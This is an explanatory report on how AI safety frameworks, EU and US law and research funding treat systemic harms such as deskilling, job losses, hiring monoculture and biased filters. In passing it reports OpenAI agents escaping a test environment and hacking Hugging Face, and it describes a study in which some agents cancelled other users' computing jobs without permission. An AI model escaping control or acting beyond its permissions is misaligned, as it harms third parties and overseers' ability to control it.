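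The legal case for the move rests on the Act's definition, which covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. A simple hiring tool can discriminate as easily as an advanced model, so on a strict reading discrimination isn't specific to advanced models. Opponents can cite the same definition, because it also mentions negative effects on society as a whole and on fundamental rights, which in EU law include protection from discrimination.

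The strict reading would also leave out much systemic harm, because even weak models can cause such harm when they are widely used. Large-scale job losses fit the definition better, since they probably become more likely as models improve.

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess four risks:

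- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Companies must also look for other systemic risks (in the EU sense) to public health, safety and fundamental rights. They estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk they identify and compare the result with limits they set in advance. A company is supposed to release a model only when every identified risk is acceptable.

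This means a model's release can depend on its social harms. In the Code's fourth safety commitment, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories agree to decide whether to proceed based on whether the systemic risks are acceptable. The commitment also covers risks beyond the four compulsory ones. If a company decided that its model posed a systemic risk to fundamental rights, it would have to bring that risk within its limits too.

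In practice the company decides which additional risks to identify and how much risk to accept. CSET notes that the company needs to publish only summaries, and only in limited circumstances. OpenAI's governance framework, which also serves as the public summary of its EU policy, lists only the four compulsory risks. One company's summary can't show what all the signatories do, but it suggests that the open-ended part of the Code may add little unless regulators press for more.

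The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. CSET reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the Code and that Meta refused to sign. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and its timetable allowed the Commission to enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, as the EU defines it, is therefore now enforceable law, while the list of four risks remains guidance on how to meet that duty.

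### US laws and the single incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines harm more narrowly. OpenAI's governance framework reflects this definition by including risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". The law itself also counts serious injuries. It covers only incidents in which an AI system helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

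The financial threshold is far lower than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the law covers smaller disasters. But it requires the harm to come from a single incident, which excludes systemic harm, however large. If AI reduced the incomes of a million clerks and translators by $1,000 each, they would lose $1 billion in total. The loss would come from many separate decisions by employers and clients, so there would be no single incident to report.

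New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, including in its approach to catastrophic risk.

Neither state requires a company to get permission before it releases a model. California's law mainly requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents. Three federal proposals would go further: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval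 before the release of any advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. None of the three is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

Company policy and public law are similar partly because lawmakers borrowed from companies. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Lawmakers may therefore be less likely to cover a risk that companies leave out, although European officials included manipulation after OpenAI had dropped it from its own list.

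### Public safety bodies have narrowed their remits

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

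Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work would not change under its new name. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament ten days later, added that the name better reflected the priorities the institute had always had. Other parts of the department would deal with bias, for example through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government was therefore making an existing division of labour explicit, not leaving bias without any official responsible for it, though this doesn't show that the division works.

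The *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope a year later for a different reason. Its 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It selected risks by how far they depend on the newest models, rather than by how suddenly they strike. It therefore dropped bias and copyright but kept some slow harms, including those to jobs and human autonomy, which matter a great deal to critics of the safety agenda. However, the report makes no policy recommendations, so its chapter on jobs does not commit any company or government to act.

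### Research on jobs and society

Some of the organisations that exclude social harms from their thresholds study them elsewhere. In March 2026 Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark. It combines three existing teams, which stress-test models, study how people use AI, and track its effects on jobs and the wider economy. The company hired the economist Anton Korinek to study how very powerful AI could change economic activity. Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, joined to work on AI and the rule of law. Anthropic lists jobs and the economy first among the institute's four research areas, and another area includes how misuse of AI could damage social cohesion.

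This is strong evidence against the claim that AI companies ignore systemic harm. The institute can use information that only a company building frontier models has, and it plans to meet workers and industries that face displacement. Zoë Hitzig, another of its first recruits, was hired to connect Anthropic's economic research to model training and development. If that works, findings about jobs could change what the company builds.

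But Anthropic does not make a model's release depend on the institute's research. It says that what the institute learns from the public will "inform" how the company acts, so managers could hear about a serious effect on employment and still release the model. The Responsible Scaling Policy refers to societal impacts research as separate work on "other concerns" and sets no threshold for it.

The work of Britain's AI Security Institute is also broader than its new name suggests. The institute lists societal resilience among its research areas, aiming to help society withstand the adoption of AI across critical sectors. Another area, human influence, covers how AI could sway people's views and reduce their autonomy. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding a year, and companies let it test leading models before release.

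That early access gives the institute some influence over releases. It describes its role as testing models, informing governments and supporting companies' safety decisions, and it mentions no power to block a model. A company might still delay a release if the institute found a serious problem. A delay seems more likely for a flaw in the safeguards against hacking, which engineers can try to fix, than for a forecast that banks or hospitals will become too dependent on AI.

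OpenAI also does related work outside its Preparedness Framework. It has studied how its products affect emotional well-being and whether they treat users fairly, and it has supported state laws on labelling AI-generated content. Like Anthropic's research on jobs, this work is not tied to any safety-framework threshold that could stop a model.

A company could hold back a model because of its effects on work or skills, even if its framework doesn't cover them. Google, for example, notes that its other safety practices address risks outside its framework and may call for stricter measures. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set no threshold that would require them to hold back a model for such effects, and the EU Code would require it only if a company had first identified those effects as a systemic risk under the EU's definition.

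## Why is the agenda shaped this way, and does catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

Chalkidis and Søgaard found almost no research on deskilling or addiction at the main AI conferences. They propose five connected reasons for the neglect: legal compliance, commercial incentives, ease of identification, easy wins and the AI industry's hold on academic research. They did not test these reasons, and they describe the list as incomplete and "heavily based on our perception", so the reasons are best read as hypotheses.

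### Five possible causes

Companies must obey the law, so they may work first on harms that it covers, such as discrimination and illegal content. If so, their priorities should change when the law does. OpenAI, for example, dropped persuasion from its main safety framework in 2025, then covered manipulation again in 2026 to meet European rules. But compliance can't explain why companies began testing whether their models could help with biological weapons, because they wrote those policies first and lawmakers borrowed from them. Fourteen US states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, as Babwah Brennen reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. If compliance drives research, companies should soon publish more about chatbots' effects on vulnerable users, while work on deskilling lags behind.

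Commercial incentives fit the pattern better. Customers want answers they can trust and a product that doesn't offend them, so companies gain by reducing false statements and hate speech, which are among the most studied topics. They gain much less by encouraging people to cut back on chatbot use, one of the remedies Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest for addiction. If this explanation is right, companies should neglect harms to people who aren't their customers, such as a translator who loses work because her clients have bought an AI model. Exceptions include OpenAI's research on emotional well-being and Anthropic's on jobs, though either company might do such work partly for its reputation.

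Some harms are also easier to identify than others. A filter can find a toxic sentence in a text, but a lost skill may take months to become apparent. If this difference explains the agenda, we would expect researchers to take up a neglected harm once someone builds a good test for it. However, Chalkidis and Søgaard's results suggest that it isn't the main cause. False information is one of the two most studied topics at the conferences they searched, even though they say it is often hard to identify because people contest the facts and checking takes work. Commercial demand for accurate answers probably better explains why it is studied so much.

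Researchers may prefer problems where they expect quick progress. Academics need publications, and they can attack a model or train a filter on labelled data without following anyone over time. Measuring deskilling could mean tracking the same people across many conversations. If this explanation is right, studies of people should be rare, as Silva and Oduro found. But such studies would be just as rare if researchers avoided harms like deskilling because those harms were hard to identify.

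The last proposed cause is that AI companies have so much of the money, computing power and talent that academics follow their lead. If so, researchers further from the industry should choose different topics. Strauss and colleagues found that research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities, but that universities devoted only a slightly larger share of their papers than companies did to AI's riskiest everyday uses. Chalkidis and Søgaard found a similar pattern at FAccT, which welcomes critical work on AI. The industry's influence may extend to its critics, but it seems more likely that other obstacles, such as the cost of studying people, also keep deskilling off the agenda.

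### Is catastrophe "stealing all the attention"?

Many critics blame the focus on catastrophe for the neglect of other harms, though none of the five causes involves catastrophe. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Mills (2026) interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, for Axios in November. Mollick said people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that "the focus on existential risk is stealing all the attention". Existential risk here means the risk that AI will kill everyone or permanently end human control. Mollick wants governments to find ways to encourage firms to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. He fears people won't be able to talk about anything else if they panic about extinction.

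In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". *Attention on Existential Risk from AI*, an analysis from late 2023, collects her remark and eight others like it, and notes that people on both sides rarely offered evidence. Some critics did suggest that the shift happens because institutions have limited attention and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. But attention to AI catastrophe could instead come at the expense of subjects unrelated to AI, or it could make people more interested in AI's other harms.

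The claim could be true of public attention and false of research funding, talent or legislative time, so each needs its own evidence.

### Public attention

The best evidence is on public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in the UK and the rest in the US. Different groups read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat, AI's immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

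Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Reading about existential risk raised their ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it also raised their ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. That increase was smaller in the third experiment, and no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

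One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the correction. The third experiment found no such drop, with 4,800 participants compared with 3,000 in the second.

These experiments measured people's reactions to five headlines, so they can't show what months of coverage would do. They also didn't measure effects on funding, staffing or law. Participants could rate every risk as serious, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

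Data on searches and news coverage support the same conclusion, though more weakly. *Attention on Existential Risk from AI* used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other AI topics. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in copyright fell slightly and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose slightly, but the method assumes that no hidden factor drove interest in several topics at once, which is unlikely. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists focused more than researchers did on tangible harms to society. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs.

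All this evidence predates September 2026, when warnings from AI researchers caused new alarm. Mollick spoke after that, and his claim could be true of the new alarm even if it was wrong in 2024.

### Funding and talent

Philanthropists give far more to AI safety than to addressing AI's effects on work and society. The largest safety funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). Ten American foundations have pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, an initiative whose concerns include labour, education and democracy, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future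 for AI* (2025). That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026. Humanity AI's first grants totalled $18 million, for work such as journalism and public education about AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*.

But a large gap doesn't show that funding one cause reduced funding for the other. That could only have happened if Coefficient's donors had been willing to spend the same money on jobs, skills or bias. It seems likelier that they would have spent it on global health or farm animal welfare, two of their other big causes, and Coefficient is increasing its giving to both.

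Grants from 2023 also suggest that catastrophic risk did not crowd out other concerns, at least in the short run. *Attention on Existential Risk from AI* reports that the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, a few months after extinction warnings were widely covered in the news. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. But foundations can be slow to change direction, so these grants are weak evidence about later years.

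Some safety money does go to systemic harms. Coefficient's $68 million grant renewal will help Epoch AI, a research group, add programmes on the economics of AI. In June 2026 Coefficient also invited proposals on AI's effects on health and well-being, especially in poorer countries, and expected to spend $10–30 million, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). But its call for founders of new safety organisations automatically screens out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risk, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). That call offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million, but would exclude a proposal for an institute on deskilling.

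There is much less evidence on whether AI safety draws talent away from work on systemic harms. Coefficient says that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries. The field therefore does compete for skilled people, but no study seems to have traced what they would otherwise have worked on. Coefficient gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that draws leading mathematicians into AI safety. Those mathematicians were unlikely to study a systemic harm such as lower wages, but a policy researcher or social scientist could more easily have chosen either that or AI safety.

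### Legislative time

Most new state AI laws in the US are not about frontier models, which suggests that catastrophic risk is not crowding out other concerns in state legislatures. Babwah Brennen counts 109 state AI laws enacted by 1 July 2026, including 14 on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois was close to enacting a new safety law for frontier models, while Connecticut had passed a narrow measure to protect whistleblowers.

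Broad protection against algorithmic discrimination almost completely collapsed that year, most visibly when Colorado cut back its 2024 law. Pressure from Washington explains this better than crowding out does. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome, but he called for laws on child safety and data centres to be spared. Legislators then passed many laws on those two subjects.

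The evidence for crowding out is stronger at some international and EU bodies. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers argued that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and job losses. The EU's Code of Practice also made it optional to assess the risk of discrimination and kept assessment compulsory mostly for catastrophic risks, though there was a legal case for doing so.

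None of the eight trends that Babwah Brennen describes concerns job losses. There are so few laws on frontier models that a focus on catastrophic risk is unlikely to have kept job losses off the states' agendas.

### Can the two concerns help each other?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, used to make the distraction argument but now says he was wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the retraction in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. Narayanan thinks the argument is wrong about advocacy groups as well as about individual opinion. He says the AI safety and AI ethics camps have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. That order covered bias, fraud and job displacement as well as the safety of powerful models.

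Mowshowitz adds that learning a new reason to fear a technology rarely makes the old reasons less frightening, though he concedes that anyone with a limited budget must choose. He thinks any damage has been to work on catastrophic risk, because hostility to AI ethics has made "safety" a toxic word in parts of Washington. One commenter on the post worries that people focused on short-term problems could draw funding and talent away from research on controlling AI. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether attention to present harms reduces concern about catastrophe.

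Concerns about catastrophic risk and corporate power came together in American politics in autumn 2026. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans. He also objected to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", as Walker reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Days later, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

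On 15 September, Sanders and the right-wing populist Steve Bannon both appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, report that both men warned of catastrophe and of the power that AI companies had amassed. The labour economist Daron Acemoglu attended, and the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten shared the platform. The World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026) criticised the event from the left, accusing Sanders and the unions of joining hands with the "fascist right".

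Eight days later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

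The alliance shows that fear of catastrophe can unite union leaders and AI researchers. A pause would also give workers more time to adapt. But the bill mainly concerns superintelligence and the safety of advanced models. Mollick could fairly reply that a pause is no substitute for a policy on how firms use the AI they already have.

Many on the left reject the premise. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), an essay in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, describes their charge of "criti-hype", or criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* that AI is little more than elaborate autocomplete. The British socialist writer Richard Seymour dismissed the September warnings as a long-running public relations game. In October, Ball argued in *We're all going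 to die, but not from AI* that the industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else.

Phillips replies that false alarms don't prove there is no danger. Many of the people giving warnings are academics, regulators or whistleblowers, and the governor of the Bank of England has warned of risks to the banking system. The historian Rutger Bregman once agreed with critics who called AI a con, but now thinks that those who warned of catastrophe have the better record of prediction (*Yes, you should panic about AI*, 2026).

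The Hugging Face attack makes the autocomplete description hard to defend, though it doesn't show that AI could cause human extinction. A company also has little obvious reason to run a publicity campaign that ends in calls to ban its main project. Ball answers that AI developers have come to believe their own myth, in which case their sincerity proves little about the danger.

*Attention on Existential Risk from AI* concludes that the dispute over whether existential risk distracts from other harms is about how large the risks are, and that agreeing on their size would end it. This is mostly right, since few people object to attention for a danger they believe in. But a foundation that took both kinds of risk seriously would still have to divide its budget between them.

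## How can a model that passes every safety test still do systemic harm?

Safety testers usually judge one text or one conversation at a time, so they can miss a systemic harm that depends on how many people use the model or on what everyone else is using. More money and attention would not by themselves bring such harms into safety testing.

### Effects too small to notice

Suppose an AI assistant made its users very slightly worse at checking facts. To detect this, researchers could randomly assign people to use the assistant or go without, then test both groups. Chance alone would make the two averages differ a little, so the researchers would need enough people to tell a real effect from noise. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level, which means they would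 wrongly report an effect 5% of the time if there were none.

They usually express the size of an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. On an IQ test, one standard deviation is 15 points, so an effect of 0.02 standard deviations is 0.3 of a point. To detect an effect of that size, each group would need about 39,000 people:

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{2(2.8)^2}{0.02^2} \approx 39{,}200$$

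Here $n$ is the number of people in each group and $d$ is the size of the effect. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. Because the formula squares $d$, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

Few safety studies come close to the size needed to detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. Google DeepMind's nine manipulation studies had 10,101 participants in total, which is large for this kind of research. Even if researchers could pool all the participants into two equal groups, they would have only about a 17% chance of detecting an effect that small.

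The leading assistants have about a billion users each. If one of them lowered a billion people's scores by 0.02 standard deviations, hardly anyone would notice a change in themselves. But if the scores followed a bell curve, about 1.1 million more people would fall more than two standard deviations below the original average, where a teacher or doctor might decide someone needs help.

This doesn't make every tiny effect important. The same assistant might do slightly more good than harm. An effect this small is also hard to trust, even in a huge study, because a slight difference in who drops out could produce it.

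Sample size is less of an obstacle for AI companies, which could easily include 80,000 users in a trial. But they would have to run it after release and measure something harder to record than clicks. Such a trial also can't detect an effect that reaches both groups. If translators' pay falls because their clients have started using AI, it falls whether or not the translators use the assistant themselves, so comparing the two groups would show no difference.

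### Errors that coincide

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model, so their errors coincide. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field contains the same crop.

Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. If they all use one model that gives her the same result every time, the chance is one in five.

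| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants rejected, in one employer's audit | 20% | 20% |
| Average rejections per good applicant | 2 | 2 |
| Good applicants accepted by all ten | 11% | 80% |
| Good applicants rejected by all ten | 0.00001% | 20% |

An auditor who checks any one employer finds the same error rate in both cases, and the total number of mistakes across employers is also the same. Only someone who can follow applicants from one employer to the next would see that the shared model makes all its mistakes about the same people.

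*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that employers can end up with worse staff by sharing a model than by relying on their own recruiters, even if the model is more accurate.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Neither firm can observe the candidates' true quality, so each relies on either its own recruiter, who ranks the candidates with some error, or an algorithm that makes fewer errors but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. The benefit to society is the combined value of the two people hired.

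The algorithm helps whichever firm hires first. But if both firms use it, the later firm gets the algorithm's second choice, and both firms miss a brilliant candidate whom the algorithm has wrongly ranked third. A recruiter judging independently might spot that candidate. So the later firm would do better with a recruiter who was as accurate as the algorithm, at least under the conditions that Kleinberg and Raghavan set out.

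Now imagine that the algorithm gradually improves. At some point, its extra accuracy exactly makes up for its lack of independence, and a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well with either method. At that point:

$$W_{AA} = U_H + U_{AH} < U_H + U_{HH} = W_{HH}$$

$W_{AA}$ is the combined value of the two people hired when both firms use the algorithm, and $W_{HH}$ is the combined value when both use recruiters. $U_H$ is the expected value of a recruiter's choice for the firm that hires first. $U_{AH}$ is that value for the firm that hires second if its rival used the algorithm, and $U_{HH}$ is that value if its rival used a recruiter. $U_{AH}$ is lower than $U_{HH}$ because a rival with a more accurate ranking is more likely to have taken the best person already. If the algorithm then becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm will prefer it whatever the other does,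 although both would do better if they kept their recruiters.

The loss can be small. It is about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, and in another, with three firms, each firm gets a value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. A much more accurate algorithm can make everyone better off, and under some assumptions about the errors in rankings, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Robert Kleinberg (not Jon Kleinberg, who wrote the earlier paper), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), proves that in a more general version of the model, self-interested firms still achieve at least half of the best possible total. Its main result assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If advice can violate this assumption without limit, the loss can also grow without limit. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos find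 their result reassuring, but it rules out only the worst outcomes, since a labour market that lost even a tenth of its potential would be in serious trouble.

### Does a shared model leave more people without work?

Raghavan has since criticised a popular version of the case against monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. Once the shared model's top-ranked applicant has taken a job, the second-ranked applicant is the best candidate left for the next employer. The ten-employer example suggests otherwise because it assumes that employers accept everyone who passes. Good applicants get eight offers each on average whether the employers share a model or make independent errors, but independent errors spread those offers over more people, so the employers fill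 more jobs.

In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), Peng and Garg find that when employers all evaluate applicants with the same method, the total number of people hired doesn't change, and every applicant is at least as likely to get their first choice of employer. But some strong applicants who would almost certainly have found a job if employers had used different methods face a substantial risk of finding none.

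This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture must raise unemployment, but it doesn't help the strong applicant whom every employer now underrates. The reply also assumes a fixed number of places, which is reasonable for jobs but less so for loans. If several banks share a credit model and all refuse a sound borrower, they don't have to lend the money to someone else.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture makes employers more likely to shut out a whole racial or other social group. Whether it does depends on assumptions about the algorithms' biases, and discrimination may be easier to find and correct in a single algorithm. They accept that a variety of algorithms usually contains more information than one equally good algorithm. An employer could recover this benefit by combining many algorithms into one, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

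### Measurements on real models

Employers that buy models from different companies may still get models that make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' published answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guesses. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

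This also affects safety testing, because testers often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that these graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, since a grader that makes the same mistake as the model accepts its wrong answer.

In a simulation with real CVs, Kim and colleagues had each employer interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% isn't an error rate. When Kim and colleagues limited each employer to one hire, applicants who found work got jobs they liked more if every employer used the same model, much as Peng and Garg had predicted. Employers did best with the latest models, whose accuracy outweighed their similarity to one another.

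*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. Each model repeatedly chose between two applicants for a job. The share of applicants that all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% afterwards. Much of the rise probably came from better judgement, because the models paid more attention to skills and qualifications and so agreed more often. But they also became 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants. Among post-trained models, the share rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on race, sex and age. The paper concludes that evaluating models individually isn't enough to understand the risks of using them across a labour market.

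The best evidence from actual hiring concerns an older kind of AI. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used software from pymetrics that scored applicants on how they played online games. Of people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, which is more than chance would predict. In a simulation, people had to apply for 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

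The vendor's published analysis pooled all the applications and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found such a gap for Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could assess. An audit that pools many employers can therefore miss discrimination in individual positions, and an audit of a single employer can miss applicants who are rejected repeatedly across employers.

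### Choices that make sense for each company

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, each firm sensibly adopts an algorithm, but both firms end up worse off. Hazra and colleagues describe a similar problem with watermarking, in which a company hides a pattern in its model's output so that software can identify the output as AI-generated. They argue that if all companies did this, everyone might benefit, perhaps even the companies, because people could trust what they read. But a company that acted alone might make its text less natural and lose customers to its rivals.

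The structure is that of the prisoner's dilemma. In the table, the numbers are invented profits for two companies, A and B:

| | B watermarks | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A watermarks | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A does not | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If company B watermarks its model's text, company A can earn 3 by doing the same or 4 by refusing. If B refuses, A can earn 1 by watermarking or 2 by refusing. A does better by refusing in either case, and so does B. They both refuse and earn 2 each, although they could have earned 3 each by watermarking. A safety test would reveal nothing wrong with either company's model, because each unmarked text may be harmless and accurate.

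A fine of 2 for leaving text unmarked would reverse the choice. A company that refused to watermark would then earn 2 if the other company watermarked and 0 if it didn't, so it would earn more by watermarking in both cases. Hazra and colleagues want governments to make watermarking compulsory, though they admit that skilled users can get around watermarks.

Whether real companies face this dilemma depends on their profits. If customers couldn't tell watermarked output from unwatermarked output, being the only company to watermark would cost little, and the dilemma would largely disappear. If only the public benefited from watermarks, the companies would have no shared interest in a rule and would probably oppose one. The table describes only the case in between, and Hazra and colleagues give no figures to show that real companies are in it.

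### When everyone has their own agent

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can also produce poor results as a group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five leading models in 77 simulated scenarios where several people needed the same limited resource. In these scenarios, researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients sought urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups arranged a joint meal or trip. Current models could handle each person's request on its own, so failures would mainly reflect poor coordination.

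The researchers compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents, one per person, that could message each other. On average, the teams did worse in all four settings. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value from the computing budget, and the team achieved 30%. In the programming queue, the figures were 92% and 81%. In the clinic, the single agent rearranged the calendar for 84% of urgent patients, and the team did so for 71%.

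Inaction and poor timing were bigger problems than selfishness. As teams in the computing scenarios grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. When groups booked a meal or trip, a member's special request almost always went to the agent making the booking, but it often arrived after that agent had booked. Some models did cancel or shrink other users' computing jobs without permission, but the group usually scored higher when this happened.

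Better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate in the clinic to 95%, which more than closed the gap. The failures may therefore be fairly easy to prevent in a workplace where someone is in charge of all the agents. It is less clear who would give common instructions to agents belonging to strangers. A single agent for everyone would solve the coordination problem but bring back the risk of monoculture, since one mistake could affect every user.

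### Harm from the safeguards themselves

A safety measure can also do harm while passing its own tests. For example, studies that Silva and Oduro cite suggest that a filter may treat ordinary speech in African American English as offensive.

An average error rate can hide harm to one group. Suppose a filter checks a million harmless messages, of which 50,000 are in African American English, and wrongly blocks 4% of those and 1% of the rest. It blocks 2,000 messages in the dialect and 9,500 others, an overall error rate of 1.15%. A company that accepted error rates of up to 2% would approve the filter, even though it was four times as likely to block a harmless message if it was in the dialect. If many websites used the same filter, speakers of the dialect would have their messages wrongly blocked more often on all of them.

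These numbers are invented, and Silva and Oduro give no error rates for real filters. This problem is easier to test for than the others, because a developer can measure errors separately for each dialect before release, but safety researchers seldom look for it. Of the 91 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found on evaluating harm and trustworthiness, none made race a major topic.

### A safe part in an unsafe system

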